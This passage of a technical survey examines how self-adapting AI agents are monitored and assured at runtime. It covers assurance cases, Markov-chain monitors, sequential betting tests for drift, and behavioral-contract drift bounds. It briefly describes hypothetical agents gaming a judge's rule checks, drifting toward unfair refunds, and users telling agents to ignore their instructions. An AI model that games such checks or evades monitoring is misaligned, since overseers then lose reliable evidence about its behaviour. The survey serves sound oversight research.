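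The controller puts the new rate into its model and checks 147 configurations: seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds. It discards those that break a requirement and picks the most efficient of the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. It switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off before changing speed. From time to time, it briefly switches on unused sensors to check whether they have recovered.

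The second case study is a prototype currency-trading system in which the controller chooses between two providers for each of six services. At least 90% of transactions must succeed, and the total response time must be at most five seconds. When a source of market prices became less reliable, the controller switched to a better one. This raised overall reliability enough for the controller to replace another service with a faster but slightly less reliable one. If the controller finds no acceptable combination within two seconds, the system stops placing orders.

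Calinescu and colleagues also ran 120 experiments on vehicles with three to six sensors, randomly varying the energy use and the weights in the cost formula. The controller found an acceptable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did. All the disturbances were simulated and were of kinds the designers had prepared for.

The vehicle's model can predict how an untried configuration will behave because engineers know how a sensor's rate affects the number of measurements. The controller can therefore evaluate all 147 options before it chooses one. No comparable formula predicts how a new sentence in the refund agent's memory will affect its refunds. A chain estimated from past conversations can show the effect only after the agent has used the sentence with real or simulated customers.

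### An argument completed during operation

Regulators and customers in safety-critical industries usually ask for an assurance case rather than a test result alone. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

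ENTRUST leaves part of this tree blank when the system is released. Before release, the engineers prove that the controller can't get stuck, that it finishes every analysis it begins, and that it always orders the vehicle to stop when the two seconds run out. These results hold whatever the sensors do. The engineers leave placeholders for the claims about 20 measurements and 120 joules, because the evidence depends on sensor rates that nobody knows yet. Each time the controller selects a configuration, it fills the placeholders with the results of its check and saves that version of the assurance case. An auditor can later look up why the vehicle was using sensors 1 and 2 at a given moment. In systems that people supervise, an operator can also review the argument before approving a major change.

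Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle itself works correctly and that its requirements are the right ones, so other parts of the assurance case have to establish both. This is reasonable for a vehicle, but in the refund agent the managed system is a language model that rewrites its own procedures. Making the same assumptions there would mean taking for granted most of what the shop is worried about.

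ENTRUST is based on a general idea that Weyns and colleagues call perpetual assurances. People and the system itself keep producing new evidence that the system meets its requirements, from its first design until the end of its use. Evidence about parts that uncertainty hardly affects comes from ordinary testing before release. The rest has to be gathered while the system is running. Evidence can be produced automatically, like the vehicle's calculations, or by experts, like the shop staff's audit of refunds.

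Two of their requirements would be hard for an adapting agent to meet. First, the argument must be up to date before the system does anything the previous argument didn't cover. The refund agent's lesson about delays could affect its next conversation, so the agent would have to wait for new evidence before applying that lesson. Second, the tools and people producing the evidence need assurance too. A model checker that runs during operation must be certified for that use, and if a language model sorts refunds into good and bad, somebody has to establish how often it is wrong.

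Weyns and colleagues also warn of "model drift", where a system adapts and its model no longer matches it. For the underwater vehicle, an engineer can avoid this by updating a few numbers in the model, but a change in the refund agent may require adding a state, such as "offered store credit".

### Models learned from an agent's behaviour

Language-model agents have no design document from which to derive a Markov chain, so researchers estimate the chain from the agent's behaviour. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept that does this continuously. The software translates the agent's messages and tool calls into moves between states, and uses these to update a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. For example, an agent chooses to run a test, and the test then passes, fails or times out. A model checker periodically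 recalculates the properties the developers care about, and the software can alert a person or trigger an automatic response if a value crosses a threshold.

Koohestani applies it to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". After forming a hypothesis, the agent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25%. From such a model, the checker can calculate the probability of a successful fix or the expected number of steps, and a developer could stop a run that is likely to exceed its budget. Koohestani shows that the parts can work together, but reports no measurements of how accurate the predictions are or how long the checks take.

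AgentGuard's example queries return the maximum probability of success and the minimum expected number of steps. In a decision process, these values describe what would happen if the agent made the best choice every time. If RepairAgent began regularly repeating useless searches, neither value would necessarily change, because the better choices would still be available to it.

The same feature can be useful in a worst-case calculation. In the refund example, the maximum probability of a bad refund is 11%, reached if the agent always skips the date check, which is above the shop's 5% limit. If staff reviewed all unchecked refunds and caught two thirds of the bad ones, the maximum would fall to about 3.7%, and the shop would meet its limit however often the agent skipped the check. Such a guarantee still holds if the agent's habits change, as long as the probabilities of the outcomes that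 follow each choice stay the same.

In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) tested a related monitor much more thoroughly. ProbGuard uses a Markov chain to warn of a violation before it happens. In their household example, a robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The researchers then run the agent repeatedly and count how often it moves from one state to another. For instance, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of its 184 moves, which gives an estimated probability of about 17%.

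While the agent works, the monitor identifies the agent's current state and calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe one. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky move, but the agent can ignore it.

The table gives the results for household tasks, where the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

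| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved about four fifths of the completed tasks and eliminated about two thirds of the unsafe runs. This is a useful improvement, but an agent that is unsafe in one run out of seven still isn't safe enough to use a stove unsupervised.

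The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and uses no language model. They measured the average time between the first warning and the violation in seven simulated scenarios, and how often the monitor raised false alarms during safe driving.

| Threshold | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms |
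|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, almost 39 seconds, came at a threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it is weak evidence that the monitor can predict violations. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave no false alarms, and in four scenarios it warned of the violation more than six seconds ahead. In the other three, the average warning was under a second. Since each check took about 0.1 seconds, a warning of 0.01 seconds would arrive too late to use.

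For the household agent, a fresh calculation took about 430 milliseconds per decision. The researchers reduced this to between 5 and 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains, and to less than 50 for chains of 32 states, by calculating every state's probability in advance and looking it up later. This works because they build the chain from runs collected before deployment and don't update it afterwards, although they list online updates as future work. If the agent's behavior changed, ProbGuard would keep returning probabilities that described the old behavior. AgentGuard does update its model, but Koohestani warns that rechecking a complicated model could add substantial overhead.

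The reliability of the estimates also depends on the amount of data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving to be 95% confident that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For household tasks, where they use a stricter guarantee, they would need between 530 and about 100,000. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the monitor worked in practice without this guarantee. Even with it, a 10-point margin would be too wide for checking a 5% limit, since an estimate of 2% could mean a true rate of 12%. The required number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so cutting the margin to one point could take up to a hundred times as many.

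### What the chosen states leave out

People choose the states in both AgentGuard (Koohestani) and ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues). Developers list them by hand for AgentGuard, while experts define the unsafe situations and the conditions that describe them for ProbGuard. Adapting ProbGuard to household tasks took only about 200 lines of code, but every later calculation depends on these choices.

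A chain is reliable only if its states include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the household robot saves the note "the user will watch the stove" after a conversation in which that was true. The robot is then much more likely to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. If the chain's states record only that the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, the chain averages the cases with and without the note and gets the probability of leaving wrong for both. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too few states can miss delayed effects and dependence on earlier events, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

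Adding the contents of memory to the state would fix this in principle, but memory changes constantly and can contain almost any text, so nearly every state would be new, with no past moves to count. A practical compromise might be to add a few facts about memory, such as whether the agent retrieved a saved lesson before issuing the refund. This would separate bad refunds that followed a retrieved lesson from those that didn't, but it wouldn't show which lesson was at fault.

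### How long a change stays hidden

Even with the right states, an estimate based on past events takes time to catch up with a change. Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 cases, of which 2%, or 20, were bad refunds. Then the agent adopts its new workflow and the true rate jumps to 10%. If the monitor pools all the cases since release, after $n$ further cases the expected estimate is

$$\frac{20 + 0.1n}{1000 + n}.$$

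This reaches 5% at $n = 600$. By then the agent will have issued about 60 more bad refunds, which would cost 2,400 dollars at 40 dollars each.

The longer the agent has behaved well, the longer this monitor's delay. With these rates, the delay is always 60% of the length of the history, so after 10,000 good cases the pooled estimate would need another 6,000 cases to reach the limit.

The monitor could instead use only the latest 100 cases. After $k$ cases at the new rate, where $k$ is at most 100, the expected share of bad refunds in the window is

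$$0.02 + 0.08 \times \frac{k}{100},$$

which passes 5% after about 38 cases and four bad refunds. But a window of 100 is noisy. At the old rate, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{100}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. An agent that hasn't changed at all will exceed the limit, with six or more bad refunds, in about 1.5% of such windows. Over ten separate windows, there is about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a monitor that recalculates after every case has even more opportunities. It can also fail in the other direction. At the new rate of 10%, about 6% of full windows would contain five or fewer bad refunds and raise no alarm. Sequential tests, which add up the evidence case by case, can manage this trade-off better than a fixed window.

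These delays apply only if the shop finds out immediately whether each refund was bad. If the staff audit one case in ten, the delays grow from 38 cases to 380 and from 600 cases to 6,000.

Here the Markov chain has an advantage over counting bad refunds. The agent's log shows at once whether it checked the delivery date, without an audit. In the example, each extra percentage point of skipped checks adds only a tenth of a point to the estimated rate of bad refunds. If the monitor estimates the share of skipped checks from the latest 100 cases and takes the other probabilities from the full history, its estimate still needs about 38 cases to pass the limit on average. But the standard error at the old rate falls from 1.4 points to 0.3, so false alarms would be very rare.

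The monitor's estimate is this precise because it treats the 1% and the 11% as fixed. If the agent kept checking every delivery date but became too generous about which delays it blamed on the shop, the share of skipped checks and the estimate would both stay the same. The shop would still have to audit some refunds to detect the change.

### When the agent keeps changing

A single jump from 2% to 10% is a fairly easy case, because the new rate stays constant and the monitor eventually catches up. But an adapting agent may change after every conversation. In the notation of the update cycle, the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is $p_{ij}(\mathcal{A}_t)$, because it depends on the agent state at step $t$. A thousand past conversations could therefore come from a thousand slightly different agents, and an average over those conversations may not describe any of the agents, including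 the one about to answer the next customer.

Changes in an adapting agent differ from ordinary randomness because they may all go in one direction, especially if the agent learns from star ratings that reward generous refunds. If they do, the past rate is biased, and collecting more of the same data won't correct it. By contrast, a sensor that averages four measurements a second will produce more in some seconds than in others, but these variations cancel out over time.

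The agent's choices can also change probabilities that seemed fixed. The 11% rate of bad refunds without a date check comes from conversations in which the old agent chose to skip the check. Perhaps it did so only when the customer had attached a dated receipt. If the new agent skips the check for almost everyone, the rate could be much higher than 11%, and the worst-case calculation would be wrong as well.

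The shop could discard the old records after every update and start counting again. That solves the problem of mixing different agents, but leaves very little data. To be 95% confident that the rate of bad refunds is below 5%, the shop would need at least 59 cases without a single bad one, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.049.$$

Even an agent whose true rate of bad refunds is 2% has only about a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without one, so most of the time the shop would need more cases. An agent that saves a new lesson every 20 conversations would change before the shop had collected enough. To rely on fresh evidence, the shop would have to slow the updates down, test each version on many simulated conversations, or have a good reason to believe that most updates don't affect refunds.

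A version-by-version count also requires a record of when the agent changed. This record is easy to keep if each update creates a new checkpoint or file, but harder if another program reorganises the agent's memory in the background.

### Safety cases for training

AI companies are starting to use assurance cases too, usually called safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that a safety case must show that the risk of deploying a system in a particular setting is acceptably low, and that the argument must stand up to criticism. Habli also helped develop ENTRUST.

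OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

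*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to be aligned, isolates it from other systems, and monitors the run. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. As of September, OpenAI was still putting these measures in place.

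Like ENTRUST, this approach makes permission to continue depend on an argument staying valid, with a safe fallback if it doesn't. Pausing is a better fallback here than it was for the refund agent, because pausing a training run wastes time and money but doesn't leave a customer with a half-finished exchange. ENTRUST also has no equivalent of the dissenting report, since the same controller picks a configuration and produces the evidence for it.

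An advantage of ENTRUST is that a program can recheck its numerical requirement within two seconds of a change. OpenAI's procedure relies on people to judge whether the argument is still convincing. They would probably notice a security flaw, because somebody discovers it on a particular day. If a model's behaviour gets slightly worse at every step, they have no obvious moment to reopen the case unless the monitoring triggers a review.

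The guidelines mainly concern training, so they don't fit an agent that changes after release by saving notes, because there is no training run to pause. They could in principle apply to a product like Composer, whose developers train it continually on live use. But 卜 describes a written argument, a dissenting report, a response and a review by senior leaders, while Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours. A company working at that speed would have to get a range of updates approved in advance, as with predetermined change plans, and then show that each checkpoint stayed within that range.

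## Detecting drift and putting a number on it

A monitor that recalculates an agent's error rate after every case will almost certainly raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some sequential tests keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long they run and however often staff check the results.

### Betting that the next refund is bad

One of these tests works like a gambling game. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each case, bets that the refund agent's next refund will be bad. The odds are fair if 2% of refunds are bad, which is the rate the shop has decided to accept. Let $X$ be 1 if the refund is bad and 0 if it isn't. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by

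$$1 + \lambda(X - 0.02),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and can be anything from 0 up to 50.

If the true rate is 2% or less, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, they would leave with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible at these odds. The shop can therefore raise an alarm at 20 dollars, and the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) states the general rule that an alarm at $1/a$ limits the false-alarm probability to $a$, even if the auditors choose each new test case after seeing the earlier results.

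The best bet depends on how bad the agent has become. Against a true rate of $p$, the money grows fastest with

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p - 0.02}{0.02 \times 0.98}.$$

For a rate of 10%, this is about 4.08. A bad refund then multiplies the money by 5, and a good one multiplies it by about 0.918. Two bad refunds among the first four cases are enough to raise the alarm, and so are three among the first 24. The logarithm of the money grows on average by

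$$0.1 \ln 5 + 0.9 \ln 0.918 \approx 0.084$$

per case. It has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 36 cases. With a true rate of 3% and the best bet for that rate, the same calculation gives about 1,350 cases.

A small drift takes much longer to detect, but it does less damage per case. By the time the alarm went off, an agent at 3% would have made about 14 more bad refunds than the shop accepts, costing roughly 540 dollars at 40 dollars each. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent whose mistakes could kill someone.

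The shop doesn't know in advance which rate to bet on, and a wrong guess can ruin the test. The table shows roughly how many cases the test would need to raise the alarm with different bets.

| Bet | True rate 10% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for 10% | 36 | Usually never |
| Tuned for 3% | 96 | 1,350 |
| Half the money on each | At most 44 | At most 1,670 |

When the true rate is 3%, a typical gambler using the bet tuned for 10% slowly loses money, and the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most 17%. Splitting the money avoids this and has little downside, because the gambler reaches 20 dollars as soon as either half grows to 20. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that this works for any finite set of bets. It also shows that a perfectly tuned bet is the same as the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

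The guarantee requires the chance of a bad refund to be at most 2% at every case, given everything that has happened so far, but the cases don't have to be independent. An agent that copied its own mistakes would violate this condition right after its first mistake, and an alarm would then be justified. The test only works if someone labels each refund correctly, so the numbers in the table are counts of audited refunds.

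Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 runs in which there was nothing to detect. With six different bets and a 5% limit, the share of false results never exceeded 4.71%. The average time at which the false results occurred ranged from 14.6 to 403.9 runs. They say this shows that a badly chosen bet can make detection 28 times slower, but these simulations can't measure how long real detection takes because they contained nothing to detect.

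Other researchers have applied the betting idea to AI systems. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses it to detect changes in a model's behaviour, and *PACE* (2026) uses it to decide whether a self-evolving agent should accept a proposed update.

### When the drift starts late

The figure of 36 cases applies only if the agent is already drifting when the betting begins. If the agent behaves well for a long time first, the gambler loses nearly everything. After 1,000 cases at the accepted rate of 2%, a typical gambler whose bet is tuned for 10% has far less than a trillionth of a cent. If the rate then jumps to 10%, the gambler needs about 640 more cases to reach 20 dollars. That is no faster than the monitor that pooled all cases since release, which needed 600 to pass the shop's limit.

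The shop can fix this by topping the gambler's money up to one dollar whenever it falls below that. A jump to 10% then takes no more than about 36 cases to detect, whenever it happens. But the added money will eventually cause a false alarm, so the 5% limit no longer holds. The threshold now controls how often false alarms occur. If the shop raises the threshold to 1,000 dollars, an agent that stays at 2% will average at least 1,000 cases before a false alarm, and a jump to 10% will take about 82 cases to detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) developed a general family of such tests, called e-detectors, which *E-valuator* (2025) cites in its work on checking agents.

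The same problem affects tests that certify good behaviour. Bhardwaj and colleagues bet that an agent succeeds more often than required, and issue a certificate once the money reaches the threshold. In a check of their software, a simulated agent earned its certificate after 14 runs and then failed 340 times in a row. The certificate stayed in force, as they intended, because the theorem concerns whether the money ever crossed the threshold. If an agent keeps adapting, its certificate is evidence about the version that earned it and may be little guide to the current version. They limit each certificate to particular model versions and a particular mix of tasks. They leave open how quickly a certificate goes out of date, and suggest requiring systems to keep re-earning it.

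### A baseline that moves with the agent

All these tests compare the agent with a fixed rate of 2%. Engineers may prefer to compare it with its own recent behaviour, because an old baseline can cause false alarms when customers and products change. But if the baseline moves with the agent, the test can miss slow drift.

Suppose the agent's rate of bad refunds starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 refunds. After 8,000 refunds it has reached 10%, five times the starting rate. Suppose also that the monitor knows the exact rate in each block of 100 and uses the previous block's rate as its baseline. The agent's rate is then never more than 0.1 points above the baseline. Even with the best possible bet at every step, the gambler's one dollar would typically grow to only about $1.09 over the whole period, so the alarm at $20 would almost certainly never sound.

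With a fixed baseline of 2% and the bet tuned for 3%, the alarm would sound after about 1,800 refunds, when the rate was about 3.8%. The moving baseline can still catch a sudden jump, so the shop could run both tests. It could also let the fixed baseline change only when a person approves. If the holidays bring more difficult returns, a manager can accept a rate of 3% in December, without the baseline rising automatically because of the agent's own mistakes.

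### A score for drift

A betting test needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a refund was bad. Engineers often want a single number that also covers milder changes, such as a ruder tone or unusual tool use. Agent Behavioral Contracts is one of the few frameworks that define such a score and prove a bound on it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides an agent's rules into hard and soft ones. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a spending limit, but may briefly break a soft one, such as a requirement for a professional tone. Three numbers, $p$, $\delta$ and $k$, set how strict the contract is. The agent must obey every hard rule for the whole session with probability at least $p$. With the same minimum probability, it must recover within $k$ steps whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below $1-\delta$.

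The drift score at time $t$ has two parts:

$$D(t) = w_c\,D_{\text{compliance}}(t) + w_d\,D_{\text{distributional}}(t).$$

The first part is the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking. The second measures how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a reference mix, which engineers record while the agent is behaving well. The weights on the two parts add up to 1. Bhardwaj at first withheld their default values because of a patent claim, which has since been withdrawn. The follow-up paper gives them as 0.6 and 0.4.

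The distance between the two mixes is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the recent mix, $Q$ the reference and $M$ their average, it is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

Suppose the refund agent used to answer 20% of messages with a refund, 30% with a refusal and 50% with a question. It now refunds 40%, refuses 10% and asks questions in the remaining 50%. The divergence is only about 0.06, even though refunds have doubled. If the agent also breaks one of ten equally weighted rules, the drift score is

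$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.06 \approx 0.08.$$

If it breaks no rules, the score is about 0.02. A change that any shop owner would want to know about can therefore produce a score close to zero.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) also measures changes in an agent's use of tools, but uses the related Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without correction, this becomes infinite when the agent uses a tool absent from the reference. Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1, which is convenient for an agent that writes its own tools.

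### The drift bound

To predict how the score will develop, Bhardwaj models it with the equation

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

In each short interval $dt$, drift increases at a natural rate $\alpha$. Corrections reduce it at a rate $\gamma D$, so they strengthen as drift grows. The last term adds random noise of strength $\sigma$. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

Drift and correction balance when $\alpha = \gamma D$. In the long run, the score therefore has a normal distribution with

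$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Take $\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ per step. The mean is $0.02/0.2 = 0.10$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0025/0.4} \approx 0.079$. At any given moment, the score is below

$$0.10 + 1.645 \times 0.079 \approx 0.23$$

with 95% probability. Bhardwaj's theorem uses a simpler and more cautious inequality, which gives 0.29. Engineers can also use the theorem in reverse to choose the strength of correction. To keep the score below 0.20 with 95% probability, it would have them raise $\gamma$ from 0.2 to about 0.36.

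With the original numbers, the model puts about 10% of the probability below zero, even though the score can't be negative. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but consider it negligible for the values they have in mind.

The limit of 0.23 also gives a much weaker guarantee than a betting test, because it applies to only one moment at a time. Even if the equation is exactly right, the score is above the limit 5% of the time, so over a long deployment it will almost certainly exceed the limit at some point.

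### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested the framework on a simulated financial adviser whose contract had 12 rules that could be checked at each turn. In the main experiment, seven models each ran 60 sessions of six turns. In half the sessions, the researcher put the rules in the prompt, and software monitored the agent and prompted it to retry if it broke a soft rule. In the other half, the agent received no rules. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply obeyed the rules.

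Agents with a contract obeyed 97.3% of hard rules on average, compared with 96.1% without one. Only Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved significantly, from 83.8% to 88.2% and from 91.4% to 94.6% respectively. But agents with a contract broke more soft rules, about 6.2 per session compared with 0.1 without one.

Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unseen. But according to the same paper, one evaluator checked both groups, and the sessions that ran without a contract were replayed through it afterwards. If so, the violations should have been visible in both groups. In the follow-up paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues instead say that the baseline detects almost no violations "by construction", because an agent without monitoring has no way to report them. They now describe the comparison as a measure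 of the value of monitoring. The comparison doesn't show that contracts make agents follow soft rules better.

A second experiment doubled the sessions to 12 turns to test the drift bound on four models.

| Model | Average drift | Highest drift | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 50% |
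| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 17% |

Bhardwaj concludes that contracts kept drift bounded. But the experiment never measured drift without a contract, so it can't show that drift would otherwise have been higher. With constant rates, the equation predicts that the average score changes fastest at the start and then levels off. But GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other models' scores also rose late, which suggests that the rates were changing.

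Twelve turns may also be too few. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* cites Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift typically began after 73 interactions and reduced task success by 42%. If turns and interactions are at all comparable, most of Bhardwaj's sessions ended long before serious drift would have started.

In a third experiment, users tried to manipulate the agents at the third turn, for example by telling them to ignore their instructions. Agents with a contract obeyed at least 91.1% of hard rules afterwards, for every model and type of attack Bhardwaj tested.

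The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the theorem, because it removed parts of the contract one at a time. Without recovery, $\gamma$ should fall and drift should rise. Instead, each model's average drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery: 0.084 for GPT-5.2, 0.121 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.056 for Llama and 0.153 for Mistral. The scores didn't change even when Bhardwaj removed all the rules. Bhardwaj takes this as evidence that drift monitoring works independently of the rules, but rule-breaking is supposed to be the larger part of the score. Such exact agreement is also hard to explain if the sessions were independent, as Bhardwaj reports.

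In the published results of the main experiment, each of the seven models has a drift score equal to the average of its hard and soft violation rates, apart from rounding. For Mistral Large 3, these rates were 11.8% and 19.0%, which average 15.4%, and its drift score was 0.154. The part of the score that compares actions therefore seems to have contributed nothing, although Bhardwaj says it gave early warning of violations. Bhardwaj and colleagues later mention finding an incorrect divergence term in a drift calculation, but don't say there whether it affected the earlier results.

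They describe the equation itself more directly, as "carried, not tested". The follow-up paper is mainly about how often agents fail together, and none of its experiments estimates $\alpha$, $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. The bound is a correct result about the equation, but there is little evidence so far that agents follow the equation.

### How much the bound can promise

Bhardwaj presents $\gamma > \alpha$ as the condition for bounded drift because it puts the mean score below 1, which is already the maximum possible score. An agent with $\alpha = 0.020$ and $\gamma = 0.021$ meets the condition, yet its average score under the equation is about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The bound is useful to the shop only if $\alpha/\gamma$ is small, so engineers have to measure both rates.

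They also have to make sure correction happens. By default, the framework's software only reports a violation, and developers have to write the code to respond. In the experiments, the agent got another try only after breaking a soft rule, so nothing corrected violations of hard rules. If $\gamma$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.02, the average score rises by 0.02 per step and would reach 1 after 50 steps.

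The equation treats both rates as constant, which is a questionable assumption for an agent that changes. As the refund agent's memory fills with dubious lessons, $\alpha$ could rise from 0.02 to 0.10, which would raise the mean from 0.10 to 0.50. A bound can still hold if the rates change, as long as $\alpha$ always stays below some maximum and $\gamma$ above some minimum. The long-run mean is then at most the maximum $\alpha$ divided by the minimum $\gamma$. But past measurements can't establish those limits for future versions of the agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* lists keeping contracts valid as a deployment drifts as an open problem.

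Drift can also cause more drift, as it did when models continued trading records that earlier models had already corrupted. Bhardwaj includes a model's tendency to amplify small changes in the constant $\alpha$, but amplification should grow with the amount of drift there is to amplify. Adding a term for this, with rate $b$, gives

$$dD = (\alpha + bD - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

and the mean becomes $\alpha/(\gamma - b)$. This is stable only if $b$ is less than $\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ as before, the mean changes as follows.

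| Self-reinforcement $b$ | Long-run mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 or more | None, drift keeps growing |

An engineer who tested how well the agent responds to correction, but not how it learns from its own mistakes, could expect an average score of 0.10 and get 0.40. Above the threshold, the score would grow until it reached its maximum or somebody stopped the agent. Neither contracts paper analyses this case, so the condition $b < \gamma$ follows only from the extended equation, and nobody has measured it in an agent.

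Even a reliably low drift score doesn't show that the agent is aligned unless the score tracks the goal. Suppose the refund agent starts giving undeserved refunds to customers who complain loudly, and turns away the same number of quiet customers who are owed money. Its mix of actions stays the same, so if the contract checks only the amount and whether the customer made a request, the drift score stays at zero while the agent treats more and more people unfairly.

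The theorem limits the score but not the gap between the score and what the shop wants, and correcting the agent could widen that gap. The retry message names the rules the agent broke, so an agent that remembers which rewrites passed the judge's checks could learn to pass them without treating customers any better. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the scores measure compliance only with the rules in the contract, and warns that a contract with a few shallow rules can create a false sense of security.

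## Limiting what the system may change

Correction comes after an agent has drifted, and it works only if somebody notices. Engineers can also decide before release which changes an agent may make to itself, and require new approval for any other change. The adaptation envelope is the set of changes that need no new approval.

An adaptation envelope resembles an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that engineers have shown to be safe. Unlike a flight envelope, which limits how people fly an aircraft that stays the same, an adaptation envelope limits how the system itself can change. Speed and altitude are also easy to measure, but there is no agreed, comparable way to measure a new sentence in an agent's memory.

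The term isn't standardised either. *AgentBetta* (2026), which describes an agent that adjusts its own configuration, uses "hard policy envelope" for limits the agent can't modify during a run. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "recovery envelope" covers the changes in the environment an agent can safely cope with. That is closer to Weyns and Andersson's operational design domain, which also concerns the conditions around a system rather than the versions of itself it may create.

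### Four types of adaptation

The evidence needed to support an envelope depends on whether engineers can list the permitted changes in advance. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) distinguishes four types of adaptation on this basis. In its example, a water heater's managing system adjusts the controller so that the water reaches a new temperature within 60 seconds. Water that stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds is a hazard.

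| Type | What engineers can show before release | Example in the water heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation can't affect the safety functions | A separate device closes a valve and cuts the power if the water gets too hot |
| I | Every option is safe in all the conditions the system was built for | The system picks one of ten controller settings |
| II | Every option is safe under stated conditions | One setting heats aggressively and is safe only if the incoming water is fast and colder than 2 °C |
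| III | The method for testing new options is reasonable | The system changes the weights of a neural network and tests each version in simulation |

With Type II, the system must gather evidence that the conditions hold before it switches, and must add both the conditions and the evidence to its safety case. With Type III, the envelope has a test instead of a list of options. Because the test can be wrong, Diemert and Weber also require monitoring after each change. In their example, the system resets the controller if the water has been within 5% of the limit for more than 60 seconds in the past hour.

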